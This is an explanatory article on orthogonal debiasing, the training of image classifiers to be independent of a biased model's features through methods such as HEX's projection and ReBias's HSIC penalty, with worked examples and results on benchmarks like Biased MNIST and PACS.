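# Orthogonal debiasing: training a classifier to be independent of a biased model's features

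## Biased models, bias cues and what independence means

Orthogonal debiasing is a family of methods for training a classifier on skewed data. A classifier learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones, but it often relies on features that merely occur alongside the label. These methods take a second model that relies on such features and train the classifier to predict without whatever the second model uses.

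People mostly photograph frogs in swamps and birds against the sky, so a neural network can classify a collection of such pictures perfectly from the background. The same network will probably label a frog against the sky "bird". *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2019) uses this case to separate two kinds of information in a picture. The *signal*, here the frog's shape and skin pattern, determines the label and should be the basis for the prediction. A *bias cue*, also known as a shortcut or spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. We can tell them apart by imagining a change to the picture. A frog moved to a desert is still a frog, so the swamp is only a bias cue.

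A *biased model* predicts mainly from the bias cue, either by design or as a result of ordinary training. The *main model* must predict without the biased model's features. A frog in a swamp is a *bias-aligned* example because the cue points to the correct label, while a frog against the sky is *bias-conflicting*.

Backgrounds are the most visible kind of bias cue, but models can use others. A model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another can rely on the word "not". A model asked what colour the bananas in a picture are can answer "yellow" even when they are green. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) give this example in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. They also insist that people, not algorithms, decide what counts as bias. If the task is to detect swamps, for example, a frog in the picture is the bias cue.

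Larger models still have the problem. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, list associating butterflies with flowers as a known fault of models that match images to text. In their audit, they used one such model to search a collection of face photographs for "person", and the share of smiling faces was 12 percentage points higher in the results than in the collection. According to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), models that describe images may rely on the background even when the object is missing.

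### Why ordinary training settles on the cue

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss on the training set. A rule based on swamps already brings that loss close to zero, so nothing in the procedure then favours learning about frogs. Mucsányi and colleagues call such a dataset underspecified because several features would each give perfect training accuracy, and the data do not determine which one the network should use. Networks tend to use the easiest feature, which researchers call *simplicity bias*.

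Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) give the clearest demonstration in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They built datasets in which they controlled each feature's difficulty, measured by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs if it uses that feature alone. For the simplest feature, a single line separates the positive examples from the negative ones. A "five-slab" feature alternates between the classes in five bands and needs four pieces. Every feature predicted the label perfectly. To see which features a trained network relied on, they shuffled one feature's values across the test examples, which breaks its connection with the label, and measured how the predictions changed.

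Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all of the complex features changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence, even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. Networks could still learn the complex features when the simple one was removed, reaching 100% accuracy from the same number of examples.

The same thing happened with images. Each picture in the MNIST-CIFAR dataset places a handwritten digit above a small photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the photograph, though one of them could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the photographs alone.

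Relying on a simple feature does no harm if it predicts perfectly and the test data resemble the training data, but networks also rely on simple features when more accurate ones are available. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while the complex features still gave 100%. The networks still relied on the noisy feature and got about 95% on fresh data from the same source. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they had apparently memorised many of the examples that the noisy feature misclassified instead of learning a better feature. Neither averaging several independently trained networks nor adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs altered to fool it, fixed the problem.

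These datasets are constructed, and Shah and colleagues themselves call the step from them to photographs of frogs a conjecture. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) at least shows that relative difficulty matters when both features are familiar. It used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour in 99% of the training images. A network trained to read the digit scored 50% on test images with colour and digit unrelated, against 96% for a network trained on balanced data. When the roles were swapped, a network trained to name the colour, with the digit as the potential cue, scored 99.97%. The correlation was equally strong in both directions, but it did harm only where the cue was easier to learn than the signal. The digit-reading network also learned the harmful cue early. Its loss on bias-aligned examples fell quickly to near zero,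 while its loss on bias-conflicting ones rose before falling later.

A model can prefer a cue for reasons other than simplicity. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) shows this with a linear classifier and two equally simple yes-or-no inputs, a signal and a shortcut. If the signal is perfect, the classifier puts some weight on the shortcut but still follows the signal. If the signal is noisy, the classifier switches to the shortcut as soon as the shortcut agrees with the label more often than the signal does in training. For example, it follows the shortcut if the signal is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%. Its accuracy on new data then depends on how reliable the shortcut is there. If the shortcut is right only 35% of the time, the classifier does worse than chance, but at 85% it is more accurate than the signal. Removing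 a cue is therefore worthwhile only if the cue is going to become unreliable.

More data sometimes solves the problem. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description's length is the length of the rule plus extra bits for every example the rule predicts badly. A crude shortcut takes few bits to state, so it gives the shortest description of a small dataset. With enough examples, a more accurate signal gives a shorter one, because its better predictions save more bits than its complexity adds. In experiments on a variant of Colored MNIST, the dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes.

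If a cue even more complicated than the signal predicts the training labels better, enough data will move the network from the signal to that cue. And if a simple cue is as accurate as the signal throughout the training set, no amount of additional data of the same kind will stop the network from using it. The noisy-feature experiment fits this account only if its networks had too few examples to reach the point of switching, which seems possible, but nobody has shown it.

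Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, has mixed effects. In experiments in *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), the cue was a single marked pixel in digit images. Standard stochastic gradient descent did better than the newer optimiser Muon when the pixel was faint but worse when it was bright, because Muon learned both features at once. However, Yunis found in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) that networks trained with Muon on MNIST-CIFAR still ignored the photographs. Perhaps Muon balances the learning of features only when they are similarly difficult, which a digit and a photograph are not.

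Yunis did succeed by training a series of networks and forbidding each one from using the main weight directions of its predecessors. The first network relied entirely on the digits. Swapping the photographs between classes made later networks err more than 60% of the time, which showed that they had begun to use the photographs. Their validation error also rose, because the photographs are harder to classify. The whole family of methods shares this basic idea of blocking what one model uses so that the next has to find something else.

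### Independence, conditional independence and orthogonality

We need a definition of "without whatever the biased model uses" that we can apply in training. Let $f(X)$ be the main model's output on an input $X$, $g(X)$ the biased model's output, and $Y$ the label.

*Marginal independence* means that knowing $g(X)$ tells nothing about $f(X)$ over the whole population. For every pair of outputs $a$ and $b$,

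$$P(f(X)=a,\ g(X)=b) = P(f(X)=a)\,P(g(X)=b).$$

*Conditional independence* requires the same equation to hold separately within each label. The main model must be no more confident about frog pictures that the biased model also classifies as frogs than about other frog pictures, and the same applies to bird pictures.

Two models can be independent within each class without being independent overall, and vice versa. For example, two models might classify equal numbers of frog and bird pictures, each with 90% accuracy within each class and with unrelated mistakes. They are independent within each class, but over the whole set they agree on 82% of pictures, rather than the 50% expected under independence, because both track the label. This is why requiring marginal independence can reduce accuracy. The reverse happens when two models output independent coin flips and the label records whether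 the flips match. The outputs are marginally independent, but once the label is known, each output determines the other.

Correlation is easier to compute than either, but two scores can be uncorrelated without being independent. Let the biased model's score $U$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the main model's score be $V = U^2$. The averages of $U$ and $UV = U^3$ are both zero, so the covariance is zero and the scores are uncorrelated. But $U$ completely determines $V$, which is 0 when $U$ is 0 and 1 otherwise. A training penalty on correlation would therefore be zero even if the main model computed its whole output from the biased model's score. Mucsányi and colleagues give this as the reason for using stronger measures such as HSIC, a kernel-based measure of dependence that also detects non-linear relations.

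*Orthogonality* is a geometric property that two vectors have when their inner product is zero. What it implies about probability depends on which vectors are meant. If they are the two models' outputs over a dataset, each with its mean subtracted, orthogonality is the same as zero correlation and has the weakness described above. If they are the models' weights, orthogonality doesn't even guarantee zero correlation. Suppose a picture is described by two numbers, $x_1$ for how frog-like the animal is and $x_2$ for how swampy the background is. Each has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because frogs live in swamps. A model that outputs $x_1$ has weights (1, 0), and a model that outputs $x_2$ has weights (0, 1), so the weights are orthogonal but the outputs still correlate at 0.8.

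Bahng and colleagues prove that the geometric and statistical notions of independence agree for linear models on normally distributed inputs. If $f(x)=a^\top x$, $g(x)=b^\top x$ and the inputs have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the outputs are independent exactly when $a^\top \Sigma b = 0$. This condition is orthogonality in a geometry that accounts for correlations in the data, and it reduces to ordinary orthogonality when the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. In the frog example, the output $x_1 - 0.8x_2$ satisfies the condition because it subtracts the part of the frog score that the swamp score predicts. It does this by giving the swamp score a negative weight, so the output is independent of the cue on the training data but still uses it.

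No comparable theorem exists for non-linear networks, and Bahng and colleagues leave the general case as an open question. Results from larger networks are a reason for caution about orthogonal weights in particular. When Yunis moved the blocked-directions method from MNIST-CIFAR to a large photograph collection, the resulting networks scored 30.4% as a group on a new classification task, against 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Their internal representations were also about as similar to one another as those of the comparison networks. The constraint was meant to make the networks learn different features, but each one probably satisfied it by relearning the same features in a different arrangement.

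### Measuring success

Ordinary test accuracy does not show whether a classifier relies on a cue if the test pictures come from the same skewed source as the training pictures. Researchers therefore report *unbiased accuracy*, measured on data in which the cue is unrelated to the label, usually because every combination of label and cue has the same number of examples. They also report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy for any of those combinations.

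If 95% of frogs appear in swamps and 95% of birds against the sky, a classifier that looks only at the background scores 95% on ordinary test data and 50% on balanced data. Its worst-group accuracy is zero, because it gets every frog in the sky wrong. Balanced accuracy and worst-group accuracy can also diverge for better classifiers. One with accuracies of 99%, 97%, 92% and 60% on the four combinations of animal and background averages 87%, but misclassifies 40% of one group. Mucsányi and colleagues observe that directly minimising the worst group's loss generally gives lower average accuracy than ordinary training.

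### What the training data cannot supply

If every frog in the training set sits in a swamp and every bird is in the sky, the labels "frog" and "swamp" fit exactly the same pictures, and no algorithm can tell from those pictures alone which one its user meant. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that the problem is unsolvable without further information, and they warn that papers claiming otherwise usually rely on such information without saying so. Any outside information that separates the signal from the bias cue is an *unbiased reference*. Unbiased references take several forms, which differ a good deal in how hard they are to obtain.

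- Knowledge built into an architecture. Someone who knows that the cue is surface texture can build a biased model that sees only small patches of an image and so cannot represent overall shape. Bahng and colleagues state two conditions for an ideal set of such models: it captures the cue fully, and it captures nothing about the signal beyond what the cue already reveals. They concede that real ones may fall short on both. A looser assumption of the same kind is that the cue is whatever a network learns first, and it fails whenever the signal is the easier of the two.
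- Labels for the cue. An employer screening job applications may have each applicant's gender on record and can check predictions against it directly. Nobody has a comparable list of all possible textures.
- A dataset where the cue is uninformative, with frogs and birds spread evenly over backgrounds. Collecting one can be expensive, because somebody has to find the snowmobile in the desert. Even a small number of such examples, 1% of the training set or less, can make the problem solvable.
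- Unlabelled inputs from the target setting. Two models that agree on every training picture may disagree about frogs in the sky, and unlabelled pictures of that sort expose the disagreement. They do not settle which model is right. Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that unlabelled inputs are enough in general, and prefer a few labelled ones for choosing between candidates.
- An unbiased validation set, meaning held-out labelled data for choosing settings such as the strength of a penalty. It never enters the training loss and is easy to overlook, but a method that needs it to pick the right setting is still using outside information.

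A biased model can also help through example reweighting, which places no constraint on how the main model's outputs or features relate to the biased model's. Nam and colleagues train the two models together and give more weight to the examples the biased model gets wrong. This raised unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST from 35% to 63% when 99.5% of the training images were bias-aligned.

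## Projecting a texture network's output out of the main network

At every training step, HEX uses linear algebra to remove from the main network's output whatever a second network, which sees only texture, could have predicted. The second network relies on a hand-built texture descriptor. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, designed HEX for cases where texture is the bias cue but there are no texture labels or images from the setting where the classifier will be used.

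### A network that sees only texture

The descriptor is the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, which dates from the 1970s. Its entry $G_{k,l}$ is the number of places where a pixel of grey level $k$ has a pixel of level $l$ next to it in a chosen direction, say to the right. A 4×4 picture has 12 such pairs. In a black and white chequerboard, 6 pairs go from black to white and 6 from white to black. If the left half is black and the right half white, there are 4 black–black pairs, 4 black–white and 4 white–white. The matrix distinguishes fine patterns from flat areas, but it doesn't record where the pairs occur, so it holds little information about an object's outline.

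Wang and colleagues compared the co-occurrence matrix with two other classical descriptors on a mixture of four collections of digit images. The matrix was enough to identify an image's collection 95% of the time but its digit only 16% of the time, compared with 25% and 10% for guessing. With SURF, a descriptor built from local keypoints, the figures were 81% and 56%.

Exact counting gives a network no gradient to learn from, so HEX uses a differentiable version. Let $a$ list the grey levels of all pixels and $b$ the difference between each pixel and its neighbour, which together carry the same information as the pairs of levels. Then

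$$G = s(a;\phi_a)\,s(b;\phi_b)^\top, \qquad s(a;\phi) = \min(\max(a-\phi,\,0),\,1).$$

The function $s$ is 0 for pixels below the threshold $\phi$ and 1 for pixels at least one level above it. Each entry of $G$ is therefore a soft count of the pixels whose level exceeds one threshold and whose difference from the neighbour exceeds another. Training adjusts 16 thresholds of each kind, and a small network turns $G$ into texture features. Even when Wang and colleagues trained this branch to recognise digits, predictions from its features were correct only 16% of the time, compared with 45% for an ordinary one-layer network.

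### The projection as a regression

Let $m$ be the main network's features and $t$ the texture features. A single final classifier $c$ takes both, and HEX uses it to produce three outputs:

$$F_A = c([m,t]), \qquad F_G = c([0,t]), \qquad F_P = c([m,0]).$$

$F_A$ uses all the features, $F_G$ only texture and $F_P$ only the main features. Each is a matrix of scores with a column for every class and a row for every picture in the minibatch, the small batch of examples that a network processes in one training step. HEX then computes

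$$F_L = \left(I - F_G(F_G^\top F_G)^{-1}F_G^\top\right)F_A$$

and trains the networks so that $F_L$ predicts the labels.

For each class, the formula uses least-squares regression to find the combination of texture scores that best predicts that class's column of $F_A$ over the minibatch, then subtracts that combination from the column. Subtracting $F_G$ itself from $F_A$ would not be enough, because the difference can still correlate with $F_G$.

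Suppose a batch has four pictures, and each output gives every picture one score, where a positive number means "frog". The first two pictures show a frog and a bird in swamps, and the last two show a frog and a bird against the sky. The texture output is $F_G = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ and the combined output is $F_A = (3, 1, -1, -3)$. The inner product of $F_A$ and $F_G$ is 8, and the inner product of $F_G$ with itself is 4, so the regression slope is 2. Subtracting $2F_G = (2, 2, -2, -2)$ from $F_A$ leaves $F_L = (1, -1, 1, -1)$, which is orthogonal to $F_G$. $F_A$ misclassifies the two bias-conflicting pictures, the bird in the swamp and the frog against the sky, while $F_L$ classifies all four correctly.

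Now suppose that both swamp pictures show frogs and both sky pictures show birds. The texture scores then match the labels exactly, so $F_L$, which is orthogonal to $F_G$, is also orthogonal to the labels. It therefore can't have the right sign on all four pictures, however much the main network has learned about frogs.

The regression also needs more pictures in each batch than there are classes. With seven classes, $F_G$ has seven columns, and seven free coefficients can generally fit any seven scores exactly, so a batch of seven pictures leaves a residual of zero. With fewer than seven, $F_G^\top F_G$ has no inverse. Adding a small number to its diagonal makes it invertible, but Wang and colleagues found that estimating the number was slow and sensitive to noise. They recommend larger batches instead, so a thousand classes would require more than a thousand pictures per step.

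### Why this is weaker than independence

Scores that are orthogonal within a batch can still be dependent in several ways. The regression removes only linear relations, so it would not remove the dependence in the earlier example of $V = U^2$. It also has no constant term, so the scores can stay correlated unless one of them averages zero over the batch. The coefficients change from batch to batch, so nothing guarantees that a fixed classifier is uncorrelated with texture over the whole population.

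Another problem is that HEX predicts from $F_P$ rather than $F_L$ at test time, which saves running the texture network. If the final classifier is linear with no constant term, $F_A$ is just $F_P + F_G$, and the projection deletes the $F_G$ part. Training therefore evaluates $F_P$ only after subtracting its texture component, so it doesn't penalize that component. In the frog example, an $F_P$ of $(3, 1, -1, -3)$ would misclassify half of the pictures, even though its residual classifies them all correctly. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between predicting from $F_P$ and from $F_L$ on their synthetic data, so the mismatch may not have mattered much there.

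The paper's adversarial variant, ADV, constrains $F_P$ directly by training it to predict the label while using gradient reversal to make it uninformative about $F_G$. In gradient reversal, one part of the system, the adversary, learns to recover the unwanted information, and the main network receives the same gradient with its sign flipped, so it learns to make recovery harder. This can remove non-linear relations too, but only those the adversary finds.

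### How well it worked

The table shows accuracy with and without HEX. The last two rows come from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019), in which the same lead author retested HEX to compare it with a newer method.

| Test | Without HEX | With HEX |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, average over four styles | 67.0% | 70.2% |
| Office, tested on Amazon pictures | 11.2% | 14.7% |
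| Office, tested on DSLR pictures | 40.5% | 34.3% |
| Office, tested on webcam pictures | 40.0% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-10 with altered colours or textures | 63.9% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 12.0% | 12.9% |

PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. A network trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth. HEX improved on plain AlexNet, an older image network, by 6.6 percentage points on cartoons but only 0.2 on photographs. The best competing method averaged 70.3% accuracy, but it used three AlexNets and a style label for every training picture, and HEX needs neither.

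The PACS gain is less impressive than it looks. Wang and colleagues had trouble training AlexNet with HEX directly, so they first fine-tuned it without HEX and then applied the projection only to the top classifier. The baseline may also have been weak. *Domain Generalization by Learning and Removing Domain-specific Features* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 69.1% for an AlexNet with no correction, only 1.1 points below HEX. The paper's method, which uses style labels to identify features specific to each style and remove them from the images, reached 77.3%.

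On MNIST digits rotated to six different angles, HEX averaged 95.8%, against 95.3% for the best earlier method. ADV's six scores also average 95.8%, although the paper lists the average as 95.2%. The comparison doesn't include a plain network, so it doesn't measure how much the projection contributed.

HEX's clearest losses were on the Office data, which has 31 kinds of object from three sources. Wang and colleagues point out that the DSLR and webcam pictures have similar backgrounds and sometimes show the same objects. When one of these sources is in the training set and the other is the test set, the background remains a useful cue, so ignoring it lowers accuracy. HEX won on the Amazon pictures, the only ones with different backgrounds. Wang and colleagues offered this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it by changing the backgrounds. Predicting from $F_L$ did much worse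 than either alternative in all three settings, scoring between 5.5% and 21.6%.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues placed animated faces with seven expressions in front of seven backgrounds, and varied how strongly background and expression were correlated in training. The validation images had the same skew, so HEX had no unbiased validation set. As the correlation rose, most methods lost accuracy, while HEX and ADV stayed fairly steady. Accuracy fell faster when an ordinary small network replaced the texture descriptor, probably because that network also learned the expressions and the projection then removed them. This is good evidence for restricting the information available to the biased model, but the evidence for the projection itself is more mixed. When Wang and colleagues added patterns to digits so that the pattern depended on the digit, a network with the texture branch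 but no projection was among the best performers alongside HEX, though HEX did clearly better in the hardest case.

Texture may also be less important than the method assumes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found that a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture but largely preserved edges, compared with 28% when they shuffled small image patches, which destroys local shape. If a network relies on local shape, a texture descriptor will miss much of that cue. HEX also does poorly when the cue is colour, which a grey-level matrix does not include.

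Wang and colleagues report several problems with training. The texture branch picks up some signal, so HEX slightly lowers accuracy on standard MNIST. The branch can also learn nothing useful, in which case HEX reduces to ordinary training. The loss encourages this, because $F_L$ fits the training labels more easily when $F_G$ explains none of them. An extra loss term that trains $F_G$ to predict the labels counteracts this tendency, but they saw no significant benefit on synthetic data. Training performance also sometimes fluctuates dramatically, so they use validation accuracy to choose which version of the network to keep.

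### Recorded cues and non-linear networks

Several later methods replace the texture network with a recorded cue, such as a patient's age. In *Metadata Normalization*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) regress a layer's features on the cue inside the network and subtract the part the cue predicts. They save the regression coefficients and use them to make the same subtraction at test time. This avoids HEX's mismatch between training and use, but it requires the cue for every new example. If the cue correlates with the label, they regress the features on both and subtract only the cue's part, which protects features that help predict the label.

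In their experiments, the correction needed large batches to work well. They used synthetic images on which a classifier that ignores the cue can reach at most 83.3% accuracy. An uncorrected network scored 94.1% by exploiting the cue. The corrected network still scored 89.5% with batches of 200, and fell to 83.4% only with batches of 2,000. *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models* (2022) confirmed that the correction is weak with batches of 200. It replaced the exact regression with a penalty in the training loss, which gave consistent results across batch sizes.

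Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) use a running regression that updates as new examples arrive in *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*. They classified children's sex from brain scans, with pubertal development as the cue, and measured dependence by squared distance correlation, which is zero only under independence. For girls, it was 0.022 without correction and rose to 0.062 with a separate regression on each batch of 128. The running regression lowered it to 0.009, while accuracy fell from 86.9% to 85.1%.

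All these regressions are linear, but networks apply non-linear functions between their layers. The most common, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose a layer has values $(2, -2, 1, -1)$, which are orthogonal to the earlier texture scores $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. ReLU turns the layer's values into $(2, 0, 1, 0)$, whose inner product with the texture scores is 1, so the layer's output correlates with texture again.

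*Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-linearities* (Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues, 2024) solves this for a model's final output by training the model so that its predictions have zero covariance with the cue after the non-linear function rather than before it. In one test, a model used features from chest X-rays to predict fluid around the lungs. Age's coefficient in explaining the predictions was 2.24 without correction, 0.45 after ordinary projection and −0.01 under the new constraint. The model's ability to rank patients by risk improved slightly. Inside a network, however, the method still projects the values before ReLU, which would leave the correlation in the four-number example.

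Linear projection is still used for other purposes. *findr* (2026), a credit-risk model, projects applicants' recorded characteristics out of a neural network's features so that the linear effects of those characteristics appear in a separate, readable formula. Their non-linear effects stay in the network by design. *Privacy-Aware Video Anomaly Detection through Orthogonal Subspace Projection* (2026) projects each example's feature vector separately, so the operation doesn't depend on the batch. The network learns which directions to remove while it learns the main task, but, as with HEX's texture branch, the projection itself doesn't ensure that those directions carry the cue.

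## Penalising dependence on a network that sees only texture

ReBias replaces HEX's hand-built texture descriptor with a second neural network whose architecture limits it to small patches of a picture. It also replaces the projection with a *dependence penalty*, a term in the main network's training loss that grows with the statistical dependence between the two networks' features. Bahng and colleagues proposed the method in the paper that supplied the frog-and-swamp example. It needs no cue labels or unbiased training data, but someone has to know what kind of cue to expect and build a network that can detect little else.

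### Biased by design

The *receptive field* of a convolutional network is the area of the input that can influence one of its local features. Each layer combines the values inside a small window, called a kernel, so larger kernels give a larger receptive field. If every kernel covers a single pixel (1×1), so does the receptive field. Such a network can measure how much of a picture is green, but shuffling the pixels would not change its output.

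Bahng and colleagues built three pairs of networks on this principle. For coloured digits, both networks have four convolutional layers, with 7×7 kernels in the main network and 1×1 kernels in the biased one. For photographs, the main network is ResNet18, whose receptive field is 435 pixels wide. The biased network is BagNet18, which replaces many of the 3×3 kernels with 1×1 kernels, reducing the receptive field to 43 pixels. For videos, the main network combines information from up to 19 frames, while the biased network processes each frame separately, so it can recognise a swimming pool but not the motion of swimming. Bahng and colleagues also suggested similar restrictions for language, such as a classifier that ignores word order, but did not test them.

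In the two conditions on an ideal set $G$ of biased networks, $B$ is the bias cue, $S$ is the signal and $X$ is the picture.

- The *recall condition*, that $G$ captures the whole cue, means that however cue and pictures are distributed, some network $g$ in $G$ satisfies $g(X) \approx p(B \mid X)$.
- The *precision condition*, that $G$ captures nothing else, means that for every $g$ in $G$, the output $g(X)$ is independent of $S$ once $B$ is known.

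Networks with 1×1 kernels fail the recall condition if the cue is a striped background, because detecting stripes requires comparing neighbouring pixels. They fail the precision condition if the colours of individual pixels reveal the digit, which they do slightly, because a 1 takes less ink than a 0. Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, reran the digit experiment with the released code and varied how closely background colour followed the digit. On test images with unrelated colours, the 1×1 network scored 10%, which is chance level, when the training correlation was very strong. It scored 15.5% when only 85% of the training images had the expected colour. A network that used only background colour would have stayed at 10%, so this one had probably begun to use the amount of ink.

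These imperfections are one reason ReBias penalises dependence on the biased network instead of forbidding it. Training balances the penalty against accuracy, so the main network can keep some useful information that the biased network also uses.

### Measuring dependence by comparing pairs

The penalty is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). It checks whether pairs of examples that look alike to one network also tend to look alike to the other. A *kernel* is a function that scores how similar two outputs are. For a batch of $m$ examples, let $K$ be the table of similarities between the main network's outputs for every pair of examples, and $L$ the same table for the biased network. The simplest estimate of HSIC is

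$$\mathrm{HSIC}_0 = \frac{1}{(m-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top.$$

Multiplying a table by $H$ on both sides subtracts its row and column averages. The trace is then the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two centred tables.

The four animal pictures from the discussion of HEX, two in swamps and two against the sky, have texture scores $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. The linear kernel multiplies two scores, so the similarity is 1 for two pictures with the same background and −1 for two with different ones. The scores already average zero, so centring changes nothing. If the main network's scores equal the texture scores, all 16 products of the two networks' similarities are 1, and HSIC is 16/9. If the main network instead outputs $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, which identifies the animal, 8 products are 1 and 8 are −1, so HSIC is 0.

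With one score per network, the linear kernel gives the square of the covariance. It therefore misses the dependence in the earlier example of $V = U^2$. ReBias uses the Gaussian kernel

$$k(a,b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For the three points of that example, with $\sigma = 1$, it gives an HSIC of about 0.031, where the linear kernel gives 0. Mucsányi and colleagues explain that the Gaussian kernel in effect maps each output into a space with infinitely many dimensions and measures covariance there. Over a whole population, HSIC with this kernel is zero exactly when the two outputs are independent.

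Each training step estimates dependence from only a small batch. According to *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026), the simple estimate is off on average by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as $1/m$, where $m$ is the batch size. ReBias removes this error with a corrected formula that leaves out each example's comparison with itself, but chance variation remains and is larger in small batches.

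Bahng and colleagues also work out how the penalty affects pairs of pictures. If the biased network gives two pictures unusually similar outputs, the main network can lower the penalty by moving its own outputs for them apart. If the biased network separates two pictures, the main network can lower the penalty by bringing them together. This helps to separate a frog and a bird that are both in swamps, and to bring together a frog in a swamp and a frog in the sky. However, it also pushes apart two frogs in swamps, which should have the same label, so the penalty lowers accuracy whenever the cue and the label are correlated. A network that gives every picture the same output has an HSIC of zero, and only the classification loss rules this out.

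### Training two networks against each other

A single fixed biased network would represent one way of using texture, and the main network could become independent of it by switching to another. If the biased network recognised swamps by their green colour, for instance, the main network could use the pattern of the reeds. ReBias therefore keeps training the biased network as well. Writing $\mathcal{L}$ for the classification loss, the full objective is

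$$\min_{f}\Big\{\mathcal{L}(f) + \lambda \max_{g \in G}\big(\mathrm{HSIC}(f,g) - \lambda_g \mathcal{L}(g)\big)\Big\}.$$

The inner maximisation trains a biased network to predict the labels well and to depend as strongly as possible on the main network. The outer minimisation trains the main network to predict the labels well with little dependence even on that biased network. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the process as a chase that ends when no network with the restricted architecture can reproduce what the main network does.

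For each batch, training takes one gradient step for $f$ with $g$ fixed, then one for $g$ with $f$ fixed. A single step per batch only approximates the maximum over $g$, so the main network may at times rely on a texture that the biased network has not yet learned. Bahng and colleagues set both weights, $\lambda$ and $\lambda_g$, to 1 in every experiment, so they did not need unbiased validation data to tune the weights for each dataset.

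For images, the penalty applies to the features just before each network's final classifier. For videos, it applies to the class scores instead, which made training more stable. After training, the biased network is no longer needed. The main network predicts from the same features the penalty acted on, which avoids HEX's mismatch between training and use.

### The theory covers only linear models

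The earlier lemma, which equates independence with orthogonality for linear models on normally distributed inputs, also covers affine models with several outputs, which multiply the input by a matrix and add a constant. For $f(x) = Ax + a$, $g(x) = Bx + b$ and inputs with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the condition for independence is

$$A\Sigma B^\top = 0.$$

Affine functions of the same normally distributed input are jointly normal, and jointly normal variables are independent exactly when their covariance is zero. The covariance of these two outputs is $A\Sigma B^\top$. For independence, each row of $A$ must be orthogonal to each row of $B$ under the inner product that $\Sigma$ defines. This gives a hundred conditions for two models with ten scores each.

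The lemma does not apply to the networks that Bahng and colleagues train, which are all non-linear. For these networks, they offer the argument about pairs and a small demonstration. They generated points from three classes, each with two coordinates, a cue and a signal, which both predicted the class perfectly in the training data. Once the cue was no longer informative, an ordinary small network scored 55%, while a network trained with ReBias scored 89%. The biased networks in this test received only the cue coordinate, so they could not learn anything about the signal directly, but texture cannot be isolated so cleanly in a photograph.

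### Coloured digits

Bahng and colleagues created *Biased MNIST* to control how strongly background colour predicts the digit. They chose ten background colours, one for each digit. A training image gets its digit's colour with probability $\rho$ and one of the other nine colours otherwise. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 60 are bias-conflicting at $\rho = 0.999$ and about 600 at $\rho = 0.99$. The test images have colours unrelated to the digit.

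The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent, first as Bahng and colleagues reported it and then as Chakraborty and Das measured it in their rerun. Both teams averaged over three runs. The last four rows come from the rerun only.

| $\rho$ | HEX, original | Ordinary training, original | ReBias, original | Ordinary training, rerun | ReBias, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 22.7 | 10.2 | 21.1 |
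| 0.997 | 16.6 | 33.4 | 64.2 | 48.6 | 62.0 |
| 0.995 | 19.7 | 72.1 | 76.0 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| 0.990 | 24.7 | 89.1 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| 0.980 | – | – | – | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| 0.950 | – | – | – | 96.9 | 96.5 |
| 0.900 | – | – | – | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| 0.850 | – | – | – | 98.4 | 98.2 |

Over the four original levels, ReBias averaged 62.7% and ordinary training 51.2%, with RUBi and Learned-Mixin in between. Two thirds of the advantage over ordinary training comes from a single level, 0.997, where ReBias reached 64.2% and ordinary training 33.4%. During training at that level, unbiased accuracy climbed as HSIC fell, which fits the intended mechanism.

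HEX averaged 18.0%. Its descriptor does not include colour, which explains why it did not help, but not why it did so much worse than ordinary training. On test images with the same skew as the training data, HEX averaged only 74.1%, while ordinary training scored 100%. The projection may have removed information about the digits themselves. Chakraborty and Das could not check this result because the code for it was not available.

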